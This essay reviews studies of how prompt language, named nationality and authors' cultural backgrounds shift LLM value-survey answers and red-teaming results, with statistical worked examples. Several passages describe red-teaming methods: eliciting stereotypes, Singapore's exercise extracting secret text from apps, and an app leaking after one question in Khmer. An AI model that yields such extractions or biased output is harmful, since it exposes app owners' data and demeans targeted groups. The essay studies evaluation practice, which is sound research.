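In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) compared the effects of prompt language and a named nationality on ten models, using 63 questions and 11 languages, each paired with a country. The questions came from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One set of prompts used the local language and asked for the perspective of "a human". A second set used English and asked for the perspective of someone of a named nationality, such as a Japanese person. A third set used the local language and also named the nationality.

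The study also included prompts that specified no perspective, but most of the analysis leaves them out because models switched between answering as people and as machines. When asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes replied that an AI doesn't need any.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté ran every prompt 12 times, for 332,640 answers in all. They measured spread with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which averaged 0.10 among repeats of the same prompt. The table gives the spread between countries.

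| Prompt | World Values Survey | Hofstede's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, human perspective | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| English, named nationality | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Local language, named nationality | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Naming a nationality changed answers slightly more than changing the language did on one survey and less on the other, and neither method had the larger effect overall. Random variation between runs can't explain these differences, because each country's figure is an average over up to 12 runs, which would reduce a spread of 0.10 to about 0.03. But Rigouts Terryn and Bulté did not reword the questions, so we can't compare the effects of language and nationality with the effect of rewording.

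Naming a nationality in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to those of people in that country than changing the prompt's language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English. On Hofstede's dimensions, differences between countries in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.10 with those in people's answers when prompts were in the local language, and 0.28 when those prompts also named the nationality. Whatever the prompt, the models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

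Whether prompt language or an assigned nationality changes scores more may depend on the test. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, cite work by Helwe and colleagues in which changing the language spread 15 models' political positions about two and a half times as widely as assigning a nationality did. Helwe and colleagues used machine translation, however, so some of the spread may come from the translations.

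Naming a country can also move answers towards those of a different country. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's survey to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and named six countries in turn. Seven models' answers moved closer to those of the named countries overall. When the prompt named France, though, all eight models gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of French people.

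### Different answers in Arabic, Persian and Turkish

Zahraei and Asgari (2025), in *I Am Aligned, But With Whom?*, built a test from 864 survey questions about life and politics in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. A 2026 revision covers 26 models. The models received the questions in English and in the main local language, with three framings. The neutral framing was the question alone. In the persona framing, the model had to imagine being, for example, an average Egyptian. In the observer framing, it had to say how an average Egyptian would answer. A score of 1 meant the model's answers matched the people's average exactly.

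Switching from English to any of the three local languages lowered the average score with both the persona and the observer framing. The drop ranged from 0.016 for the persona framing in Arabic to 0.092 for the observer framing in Persian. The answers also became less specific to each country. Models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 46.5 per cent of questions in English and 66.5 per cent in Arabic. The surveys of people show differences within this group, for instance between the Gulf states and North Africa. Zahraei and Asgari can't tell whether the models have less cultural knowledge in these languages or are worse at the languages themselves.

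Refusals depended on the framing as well. Zahraei and Asgari report that switching to the local language reduced refusals with the persona framing and increased them with the observer framing. Their averages for the 29 most sensitive questions are less neat, because refusals fell in both cases:

| Framing | Refusals in English | Refusals in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 24.1% | 16.2% |
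| Observer | 17.6% | 16.4% |

The local language cut refusals by about 8 percentage points with the persona framing, but by only about 1 point with the observer framing. In English, switching from persona to observer alone changed the refusal rate by 6.5 points. The refusal counts are also rough. When three people checked 500 replies that an automated judge had labelled as refusals, they found that 27 per cent contained a real answer.

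### Why a shift is not evidence of understanding or of an author effect

If a model understood a culture, its answers would change in the right direction, by about the right amount, on the right questions. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's models varied between countries almost as much as people did on the World Values Survey, where the spread between countries was 0.21. But the models varied on different questions. On whether abortion is justifiable, the spread was 0.45 for people and 0.07 for models answering in the local languages. On the importance of knowing about science in daily life, it was 0.22 for people and 0.42 for models. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* reports that models lowered their restaurant tips only slightly when the prompt specified Japan, where people consider any tip rude.

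Stable answers across languages aren't evidence of understanding. In Zahraei and Asgari's tests, the most consistent model was a version of Llama without instruction training, which was also among the worst at matching people's views. It seems not to have responded to the language of the prompt.

Translation can change a model's score even if its values stay the same. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté noticed that a question in the English survey about "having casual sex" becomes one about sex with frequently changing partners in the German version and sex outside marriage in the Arabic version. A model could consistently approve of one of these and disapprove of another.

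These shifts also don't show that an author's cultural background affects scores. The researchers translated existing questions or added a line about a country, and none compared prompts by authors from different countries. An author in Tokyo may write in English, never mention Japan and ask nothing that resembles a survey question. The same limit applies to studies of harmful requests in different languages. Comparisons of prompts by different people, such as native and non-native writers, are more direct evidence.

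### When a difference exceeds the noise from rewording

A large shift that recurs under many wordings is still useful information, because users in Cairo will get the Arabic answers whether or not the model has any stable values behind them. Khan and colleagues say their results don't make cultural evaluations invalid. They recommend pre-registration (publishing a study's plan before running it) so that researchers can't pick the format that gives the most striking result.

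In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 country-naming experiment on five openly available models. To reduce the influence of wording, they averaged over equivalent descriptions of the respondent, such as "average person" and "typical human being". Naming a country still had a detectable and consistent effect.

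Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested the effect of prompt language more thoroughly. They gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular political quiz, four times each in English, Spanish and French. They then repeated the test with independent translations, with paraphrases and with a different political questionnaire. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models on each political axis, although some of those pairs had similar scores in English.

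Differences between languages persisted through all these changes, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts depended on the wording and the questionnaire. The evidence supports the claim that these models' measured politics vary with language, but a claim that one model moves left or right in Spanish would need checking under several wordings. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite Weeber and colleagues, who screened 15 models for robust answers, kept six, and found very few differences between five Western European languages. Some language effects in other studies may therefore come from models whose answers are unstable in any language.

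Prompt authorship needs the same kind of test, in which the difference between cultures must exceed the spread among rewordings within one culture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the author in Ohio writes five versions of her flattery test and a model scores 49, 52, 55, 58 and 61, an average of 55. The author in Seoul also writes five, and the model scores 57, 60, 63, 64 and 66, an average of 62. A team that ran only one version from each author could have found anything from Seoul 17 points ahead to Ohio 4 points ahead.

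With all ten versions, the gap of 7 points is larger than the standard deviation of either set (4.7 for Ohio and 3.5 for Seoul) and about 2.6 times its standard error, so chance differences in wording probably don't explain it. It could still be a difference between two individuals, because one woman's rewordings don't show how other people in Ohio write. To attribute the gap to culture, the team would need several authors from each place, and the gap would also have to be large compared with the differences among those authors.

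## What authors from different countries choose to test

The authors in Ohio and Seoul both wrote about flattery because their instructions told them to. Many tests give authors more choice of subject, especially red teaming, where people try to make a model misbehave and report what worked. If authors from different countries look for different kinds of misbehaviour, their overall scores can differ even when the model responds to each kind the same way regardless of who wrote the prompt.

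### Nine teams and their stereotypes

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a red-teaming exercise with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models for cultural bias: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya 23 and SEA-LION. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

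Before the event, the experts discussed nine kinds of bias, and each team voted for the ones that caused most concern in its country.

| Country | Top three concerns, in order | A stereotype the team named |
|---|---|---|
| China | National identity, region, gender | People from Shanghai are cunning |
| India | Caste, religion, gender | Brahmins are more intelligent |
| Indonesia | Social class, region, religion | Eastern Indonesia is primitive |
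| Japan | Gender, social class, race | Women shouldn't take long-term roles because they will have children |
| Malaysia | Race, religion, social class | Chinese Malaysians care about money |
| Singapore | Race, religion, social class | Poor people are lazy |
| South Korea | Gender, region, physical appearance | Women use menstrual leave to run errands |
| Thailand | National identity, social class, region | Southerners are blunt |
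| Vietnam | Region, gender, age | Older people are wiser |

Only the teams from Malaysia and Singapore, which have similar ethnic groups, chose the same top three kinds of bias. No team put disability or sexual orientation in its top three. The nine kinds of bias on offer came largely from BBQ, a bias test for the United States, but IMDA had added geography and left out physical appearance. Five of the nine teams chose geography, and the South Korean team added physical appearance back.

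Local knowledge also affected what the teams noticed. In one Singaporean prompt, the author asked a model to write a conversation between three prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and to name them. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. The author flagged this as racial stereotyping, which a reader unfamiliar with Singapore might have missed.

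The votes show what each team thought mattered, but the teams could not choose freely on the day because the organisers gave them all the same five categories: gender, region or nationality, race or religion, social class, and an open category for subjects such as caste. Teams earned bonus points for covering at least four of these, which would have made their choices more alike. The Chinese team still paid less attention to religion, in line with its vote. Each team was very small, so its priorities may not represent those of its country.

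### What the Singapore counts measure

The in-person event produced 1,335 successful prompts, 69.4 per cent of them in regional languages and 30.6 per cent in English. IMDA took this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warned that participants' language skills had some influence. Participants also submitted more answers in regional languages (1,380) than in English (829), so regional languages would have supplied 62.5 per cent of the successes even if annotators had accepted the same proportion of both.

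The annotators accepted 67.2 per cent of the regional-language submissions and 49.2 per cent of the English ones. These rates measure how often an annotator agreed with the person who submitted the answer. They don't measure how often the model failed, because participants submitted only answers they already considered biased, so prompts that the model handled well aren't counted. A model that gave a biased answer once in a hundred tries could have the same acceptance rate as one that did so fifty times.

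The annotators also differed, with IMDA staff judging the English answers and one annotator from each country judging those in its regional language. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report*, written by two members of the Japanese team, adds that this annotator belonged to the same national delegation as the five prompt writers, and that the best teams won prizes. The regional-language session came after the English one, and participants could reuse their English prompts.

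Acceptance rates don't reliably show which language was easier to attack. According to the University of Tokyo account, the Indonesian, Malaysian and Singaporean teams said after the event that they found it easier to get harmful answers in English. But IMDA lists the same three countries among those with high success rates in their regional languages.

The breakdown by subject has a similar problem. Gender bias made up the largest share of successes, and IMDA suggested that such figures could help developers decide where to strengthen safeguards. Adding up the English and regional-language results gives the following:

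| Subject | Submitted | Accepted | Share of submissions | Share of successes | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 570 | 348 | 25.8% | 26.1% | 61.1% |
| Region or nationality | 510 | 302 | 23.1% | 22.6% | 59.2% |
| Race or religion | 505 | 305 | 22.9% | 22.8% | 60.4% |
| Social class | 426 | 253 | 19.3% | 19.0% | 59.4% |
| Open category | 198 | 127 | 9.0% | 9.5% | 64.1% |

Gender came first because participants submitted more answers about it. They may have tried it more often or found it easier to get biased answers about it, and we would need a record of every attempt to know which.

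### Who starts which conversation

The Singapore teams had categories to fill, but participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) had much more freedom. The 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. They chose their own subjects, but the researchers asked for two conversations about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial.

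Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening prompts into 22 topics by similarity of meaning and left out the roughly 30 per cent that fitted none. They then estimated how the chance of choosing each topic varied with gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, after accounting for the type of conversation. Eleven per cent of the coefficients were statistically significant, compared with the 1 per cent or so expected by chance. People from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did, and older people asked more about elections and travel.

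Background therefore affects what people ask about, but other influences were at least as visible. The type of conversation was significantly related to 21 of the 22 topics, so a line in the instructions can greatly change what people discuss. The news probably mattered too, since 4 per cent of all conversations, collected in November and December 2023, were about Israel and Palestine.

People from different backgrounds also wrote many near-identical prompts. Kirk and colleagues found that 84 per cent of small groups of very similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. The prompts in one group, which asked whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. But these participants were chatting, not looking for failures, and experts whose task is to find bias in their own country may choose more distinctive subjects.

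Model rankings also changed with the choice of participants. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants from Africa, and Llama 7B fell seven among those from Asia. Some of this could reflect the topics people chose rather than the answers they preferred, since Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations and worse in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. To limit this effect, Kirk and colleagues used only participants with equal numbers of each type of conversation. They also found that people rated answers differently even when the prompts were nearly the same. Rankings from random groups of 100 people were unstable, however, so any one regional shift may be partly noise.

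PRISM also tested what happens when a group of participants picks its favourite model for everyone. The wider American sample tended to like the models picked by groups of 100 American men less than those picked by mixed groups of the same size. In PRISM the same person wrote the prompt and rated the answer, so these results can't separate an author's influence from a rater's.

Culture may also not be the main difference between groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's rank shifted by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, compared with 1.3 between ethnic groups and 1.5 between political groups. If the prompt authors in one country are students and those in another are retired teachers, a gap between them could easily be due to age.

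### Harms that authors labelled global or local

For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), researchers from the AI company Cohere paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts per language. The speakers worked from a list of nine kinds of harm, such as hate speech and self-harm, but chose the specific targets. They labelled a prompt "global" if people everywhere would recognise the harm, as with a request for bomb-making instructions. They labelled it "local" if recognising the harm required knowledge of the culture or history, as with a Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao, an indigenous group, shouldn't receive an education.

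The share of prompts labelled local was 19 per cent in Arabic, 24 in Serbian, 26 in Russian, 34 in Hindi, 35 in Spanish, 42 in English, 45 in French and 49 in Filipino. These differences suggest that the groups chose different subjects, but they also reflect how each group understood the label. Aakanksha and colleagues warned their authors that many earlier submissions had been mislabelled. Their guidelines count a question about the best way to consume marijuana as local because many countries allow it. A local prompt also isn't necessarily about the author's own culture, since one English prompt with that label was about seppuku, a Japanese form of ritual suicide.

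The published results imply that Cohere's model, before safety training, gave harmful replies to about 36 per cent of prompts labelled global and 26 per cent of those labelled local. GPT-4 scored the replies, which may account for some of the difference. In a check on a sample of replies, GPT-4 rated 31 per cent as harmful, while native speakers rated 57 per cent as harmful. Aakanksha and colleagues say that GPT-4 may be poorly calibrated for culturally sensitive cases, so it could have missed more of the harmful replies to local prompts than to global ones.

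### The same failure rates with different totals

The choice of subjects alone can produce a gap between two teams' results. In a hypothetical case, teams in Ohio and Seoul each write 100 prompts to test for sycophancy, on any subjects they like. The model's failure rate depends on the subject, not on who wrote the prompt, so the teams' results can differ if they choose different subjects.

| Subject | Failure rate | Ohio: prompts | Ohio: failures | Seoul: prompts | Seoul: failures |
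|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on work | 60% | 60 | 36 | 20 | 12 |
| Personal advice | 30% | 30 | 9 | 30 | 9 |
| Factual questions | 10% | 10 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | | 100 | 46 | 100 | 26 |

Ohio reports a failure rate of 46 per cent and Seoul 26 per cent, although the model treated the two teams identically on every subject. Each total is a weighted average:

overall rate = sum over subjects of (share of prompts × failure rate)

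To remove the effect of subject choice, we give both teams the average of their two mixes, which is 40 per cent feedback, 30 per cent advice and 30 per cent facts. Both teams then have a rate of 0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 36 per cent, and the gap disappears. Demographers use this method, called direct standardisation, to compare death rates in populations of different ages.

Suppose instead that Seoul's requests for feedback are worded so that the model fails 70 per cent of the time rather than 60. Seoul's total rises to 28 per cent, still 18 points below Ohio's. With the common mix of subjects, however, Seoul's rate is 40 per cent and Ohio's is 36. The choice of subjects puts Ohio 22 points ahead, and differences within a subject reduce that lead by 4 points, which leaves the gap of 18. A developer who saw only the totals would think that the Ohio prompts were better at bringing out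 sycophancy, even though the Seoul prompts bring out more of it when the subjects are the same.

When the instructions let authors choose the subject, that choice is one way they affect the score, so the 22 points aren't an error. Reweighting separates the effect of that choice from the effects of wording, language and setting.

Subject choice seems to have a much smaller effect in real data than in this example. If the 36 and 26 per cent failure rates from Aakanksha and colleagues held in every language, the French set would score about 2.5 points lower than the Arabic one because it has more local prompts. In the Singapore challenge, giving the regional-language submissions the same mix of subjects as the English ones leaves their acceptance rate at 67.2 per cent, so subject choice explains none of the 18-point gap. The effect is large only if authors choose very different subjects and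 the model fails at very different rates on them.

Reweighting has limits. Ohio's rate for factual questions is based on ten prompts, and with samples this small, the 4-point gap at the common mix has a standard error of nearly 7 points. Broad categories can hide differences in what authors choose to test, since "gender" covers both Korean menstrual leave and the schooling of girls in the Indian state of Haryana. The choice of common mix may also matter, because equal shares for each category, the average of the teams' mixes and the mix of questions real users ask could all give different results.

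### Coverage against comparability

The argument for letting prompt authors choose what to test is that nobody can list in advance the harms they don't know about. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites concerns that red teams without diverse members miss some possible harms. Interviews with practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also support this argument. One practitioner had fixed 22 categories before starting, which kept the work focused on its research goals but could have hidden unexpected harms.

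Training on local harms can also make a model safer on global prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues found that, with one training method, training only on local harms cut a model's harmful replies to global prompts by 78 per cent, while training only on global harms cut them by 66 per cent.

Letting people choose what to test doesn't guarantee wide coverage, because they tend to return to subjects they know or find easy. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared dialogues from two fairly open-ended exercises, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21 per cent of the Anthropic sample and under 1 per cent of the DEF CON one, where passwords and personal data were far more common. In their own exercise at Google DeepMind, the researchers told each person which rule to make the model break and, for hate speech and stereotypes,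 which demographic group to target. The resulting dialogues were no more clustered than those from the open-ended exercises.

Neither kind of exercise matched what users complain about. Advice and recommendations made up 30 per cent of a sample of real conversations that users had flagged, but only about 1 per cent of the dialogues in each of the three exercises. To estimate how often users will meet a failure, an evaluator would have to give heavy weight to the very few prompts on these topics.

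Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that red-teaming exercises with different instructions aren't comparable. They gave an attacking model 45 versions of the instructions and had it write 22,500 attacks on five models, including itself. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. Either change would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 20 or 21 per cent. Both estimates are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models. The study also didn't test human attackers. Still, if the kind of harm matters almost as much as the model, a ranking of models is of little use when different teams tested them on different harms.

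Aakanksha and colleagues worried that the prompts their authors wrote differed in severity, so they made a second test set by translating the English prompts into the other languages. This made the languages easier to compare, but English-speaking authors had chosen every subject in the second set.

In their next edition, the Singapore organisers had every participant test the same subject. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes an exercise in which more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract secret text from simulated apps. An attempt succeeded only if the participant obtained the secret, so annotators no longer had to decide whether an answer was biased. Simple tricks often worked, and the same prompt could fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

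The apps also tended to leak data faster in languages that their developers hadn't tuned them for. In IMDA's example, a participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to break an app in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. This is a single case, and if the participant broke the app in English first, they would have known what to ask for in Khmer. These were initial observations, and a full report is due later in 2026.

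Fixing the subject made results easier to compare, but it meant the 2026 teams couldn't raise caste or physical appearance. The 2024 design, with four shared categories and one open one, seems better for an evaluation that needs both coverage and comparability, if the organisers record every attempt and exclude the open category from the overall rate. The Indian team's caste prompts could then show a developer that a model repeats caste stereotypes, but not that it is more biased about India than about South Korea, because the Korean team wrote no comparable prompts.

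## The same task written by different authors

Researchers can separate how authors write from what they choose to write about by giving them all the same task. Some have done this with everyday requests that have a right answer, and others with attempts to make a model break its rules. Only the attempts to break rules concern alignment, but everyday requests are easier to score, and they make up one large collection of prompts by different writers.

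### Writers who knew the answer in advance

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, asked whether models work better for native English speakers. They took 100 examples from each of ten existing datasets, with tasks such as multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgments, paraphrasing and article writing. Writers saw a description of the task and the answer the model should give, then wrote the part of the prompt that should lead to that answer. For a food review, for example, the writer saw a rating and wrote a review to match.

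The researchers threw out prompts that contained the answer or showed that the writer had misunderstood the task. That left 12,519 prompts by 124 people, or about 13 for each example. Prompts for the same example had the same subject and intended answer, but the writers chose their own wording. Five models then answered the prompts. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Objective tasks: native writers | Objective tasks: non-native writers | Food reviews: native writers | Food reviews: non-native writers |
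|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

On the objective tasks, the gap was about 1 point or less for every model. Reusens and colleagues report that it was statistically significant for GPT-4o, Sonnet and Qwen, so for those models the gap is small but probably not zero. For comparison, about 6 per cent of answers to factual questions changed when Kamal and colleagues reworded the instruction, though such changes can cancel out in an accuracy score. Each writer supplied between 20 and 240 prompts, so a few unusually clear or careless writers could produce a gap of 1 point.

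The food reviews were the only subjective task, and all five models did better on those by non-native writers. GPT-4o's mistakes suggest that models more often miss criticism from native writers. About 60 per cent of its wrong answers for native writers were too positive, compared with 50 per cent for non-native writers. Combined with the accuracy figures, this means that GPT-4o read about 14 per cent of native writers' reviews as kinder than intended, but only about 8 per cent of non-native writers' reviews. It read 9 per cent of native writers' reviews and 8 per cent of non-native writers' reviews as harsher than intended, so most of its accuracy gap comes from the overly positive readings.

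The tendency was even stronger for people who had learned English from native speakers in countries such as the United States or Britain, where about 70 per cent of the errors were too positive. Reusens and colleagues interpret this as a cultural difference. A habit of softening criticism could explain it, but they didn't test this.

A misreading like this could distort an alignment test. Suppose the author in Ohio means her user's cover letter to be weak, but hints at its faults so gently that the model takes it for a decent one. A judge would count the model's praise as flattery, although the model had only misunderstood the prompt.

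The tasks in which models had to write something show how a scoring method can favour one group of authors. These tasks had no fixed right answer, so the researchers compared each reply with the same model's reply to the dataset's original prompt. They report that all five models scored better overall on prompts by non-native writers. But in the paraphrasing task, native writers reworded sentences freely, while non-native writers mostly swapped in synonyms and kept the structure. A prompt that stays close to the original tends to produce a similar reply, so it can score higher even if the reply is no better.

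Most of the writers rated their own English at the two highest levels of the European scale, so larger gaps may exist for people with weaker English. Being a native speaker is an even rougher proxy for culture than country is, since a writer from Lagos and one from Leeds can both be native English speakers.

### Telling the model who wrote the prompt

In a second experiment, Reusens and colleagues told the models to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker, which did not always match who had written the prompt. On the objective tasks, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy depended almost entirely on which kind of speaker they told it to respond to.

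| Actual writer | No label | Label: native | Label: non-native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Non-native | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

Changing the actual writer changed accuracy by at most 1 point, while changing the label changed it by about 25. When the label was "non-native", Sonnet answered several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, although the prompts were in English. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it followed the instructions or their program could recognise it. Haiku, for example, lost points for explaining its choice instead of just giving it. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 0.93 or 0.94 whatever the label.

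Prompt authors often include such labels without meaning to. The author in Seoul makes her user a junior employee in a Korean office, and a model could respond to that description rather than to the way she writes.

A model may also infer a writer's background without a label. When the researchers asked the models to guess it first, the two GPT models gave sensible reasons, such as British vocabulary or awkward phrasing. But guessing didn't widen the gap between native and non-native writers by much. The extra question lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 9 points for both groups, to 0.85 for native writers and 0.84 for non-native writers.

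### Later tests of country, dialect and fluency

Two studies from 2026 follow up on these results, though neither repeats the 2024 design. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria chat in English with a customer-service agent running on GPT-4o. Each person received instructions for four shopping tasks, such as returning an order, and wrote all the customer's messages. A task counted as a success if the agent made exactly the right changes to the shop's database and gave the customer all the necessary information.

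| Group, aged 18 to 34 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2% |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% |
| India | 46.2% |
| Kenya | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 43.7% |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Within the United States, the agent succeeded on 50.6 per cent of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English of all ages and 39.4 per cent for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. That gap remained significant when the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They recruited people by race and dialect together, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two. Some failures may also have occurred because customers left out part of their instructions.

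A study that recorded only each writer's country would have missed the largest gap in these data. But with about 40 people and 160 conversations per group, the margin of error on a difference between two countries is about 11 points, so this study could easily have missed a real gap of 5 or 6 points between countries.

The models used with both sets of human writers date from 2024 or earlier. The newest follow-up, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), covers newer models, but a model wrote its less fluent prompts. The researchers collected requests for writing help that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese, and had a model translate each one into English at four levels of quality for each of content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. They put 5,000 of these prompts to 34 openly available models, and another model scored the replies on a five-point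 scale.

Raising a prompt by one level on one of these dimensions improved the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points. If the relationship is linear, moving from the lowest level to the highest on one dimension would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. Making the model ten times larger added 0.21 points. The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but tended to match the prompt's organisation and vocabulary.

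These results are weaker evidence about non-native speakers than they may seem. "Content" includes how fully the writer develops an idea, and a vague request may get a vague reply no matter who writes it. In a second analysis, which paired requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse replies. Zhou and colleagues also cite the 2024 study as evidence that models perform worse for non-native speakers, but that study found this only on the objective tasks.

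All three studies measured how well a model did a task. An author whose English is harder to follow might also get less help with a harmful request, which would make the model look safer. But the model might also fail to recognise an unusually worded request as harmful and answer it, which would make it look less safe. We can't tell from accuracy scores which of these happens more often.

### Attacks on a group by its own members

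Red teaming gives a more direct test because the outcome is whether the model breaks a rule. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks that 324 crowdworkers in the United States wrote for Anthropic. Some workers were much more effective than others, and about 50 workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. The researchers couldn't relate success to background because they collected the attacks anonymously. When individuals differ this much, a comparison of two small groups of authors may depend on who happens to be in each.

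Weidinger and colleagues compared prompt authors in their STAR exercise, in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model in January 2024. When the task was to get the model to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, they assigned half of the attacks to members of that group and half to outsiders. They expected members to know the stereotypes better and so write more realistic attacks.

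| What the attack achieved | Members | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model broke either rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| The model broke the rule in the instructions | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference between the groups. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and neither of these p-values is. But a non-significant gap doesn't show that members and outsiders are equally effective.

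We estimated 95 per cent confidence intervals from the p-values. For breaking either rule, the interval runs from outsiders doing about 1 point better to members doing about 13 points better. For the rule in the instructions, it runs from outsiders doing about 9 points better to members doing about 3 points better. The results are compatible with no difference, and also with a difference big enough to change how a developer would read a score.

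To show that two groups are equal for practical purposes, researchers have to decide beforehand what gap would be too small to matter, say 5 points, and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Neither interval here does. Even if the rates of breaking each rule had been identical for members and outsiders, STAR would have needed about twice as much data to exclude a 5-point gap.

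In STAR, Weidinger and colleagues usually had members of the targeted group rate a conversation, but they also collected ratings from outsiders. Members said that the model had broken the rule in 45 per cent of cases and outsiders in 39 per cent, with a p-value of 0.01. (The text of the paper gives 30 per cent for outsiders, but its tables give 38 and 39.) This gap of 6 points is the same size as the gap between authors in how often the model broke either rule. Only the gap between raters is statistically significant, because the researchers measured it more precisely, so the difference in significance doesn't show that the rater's identity matters and the author's doesn't.

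The rater effect was clearest for hate speech, which members reported in 50 per cent of cases and outsiders in 41 per cent. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, and the difference was not significant. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to excuse a reply that contained a disclaimer, but they seemed stricter when the model did not challenge a user's prejudiced remark.

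STAR grouped people by race and gender, not by national culture, whereas Ayad and colleagues compared raters from 12 countries. STAR's participants all lived in the United States and wrote in English, so a recent immigrant from Seoul and a third-generation Korean American would both have counted as Asian. The instructions fixed the rule, the group, the kind of use to imitate and how hard to push the model, so authors chose only the topic and the wording. Their backgrounds might have made more difference if the instructions had been looser.

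### Korean graduates test models for prejudice against themselves

Members of a group may know things about prejudice against them that outsiders don't, though STAR didn't show that this makes their attacks more successful. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* describes a 2026 study of 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans look down on these universities and assume their graduates are less able. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express this prejudice.

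The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them (63 per cent) successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 unclear. The success rate is hard to interpret because the participants judged their own attempts and no outsiders attempted the same task. Participants who were better at noticing bias reported more successes, with a correlation of 0.49. They may have written better prompts or counted more replies as biased.

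The interviews give a better idea of how background enters a prompt. Participants drew on discrimination they had experienced or seen. One said he thought of the follow-up questions only because he understood the situation from the inside. Many also counted a reply as harmful if it described discrimination as a fact of life and advised people to overcome it by their own efforts. An outsider might have accepted the same reply as realistic advice.

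The work raised participants' distress and negative mood, with effect sizes of about 1, which psychologists consider large. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and felt that others valued their group less, though their own self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Some believed the chatbot's insults reflected what society really thinks, because it had learned from so many people's writing. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of this came from being the target of the abuse and how much from reading abuse of any kind.

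Most participants were still glad to have taken part, and 14 said the session was too short. They said they were proud of their skill and wanted to protect others like them. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers, who were free to choose subjects they could tolerate, reported few negative feelings and mostly enjoyed the task. Letting authors choose their subjects protects them, but it also brings back the differences in subject that a fixed task is meant to remove.

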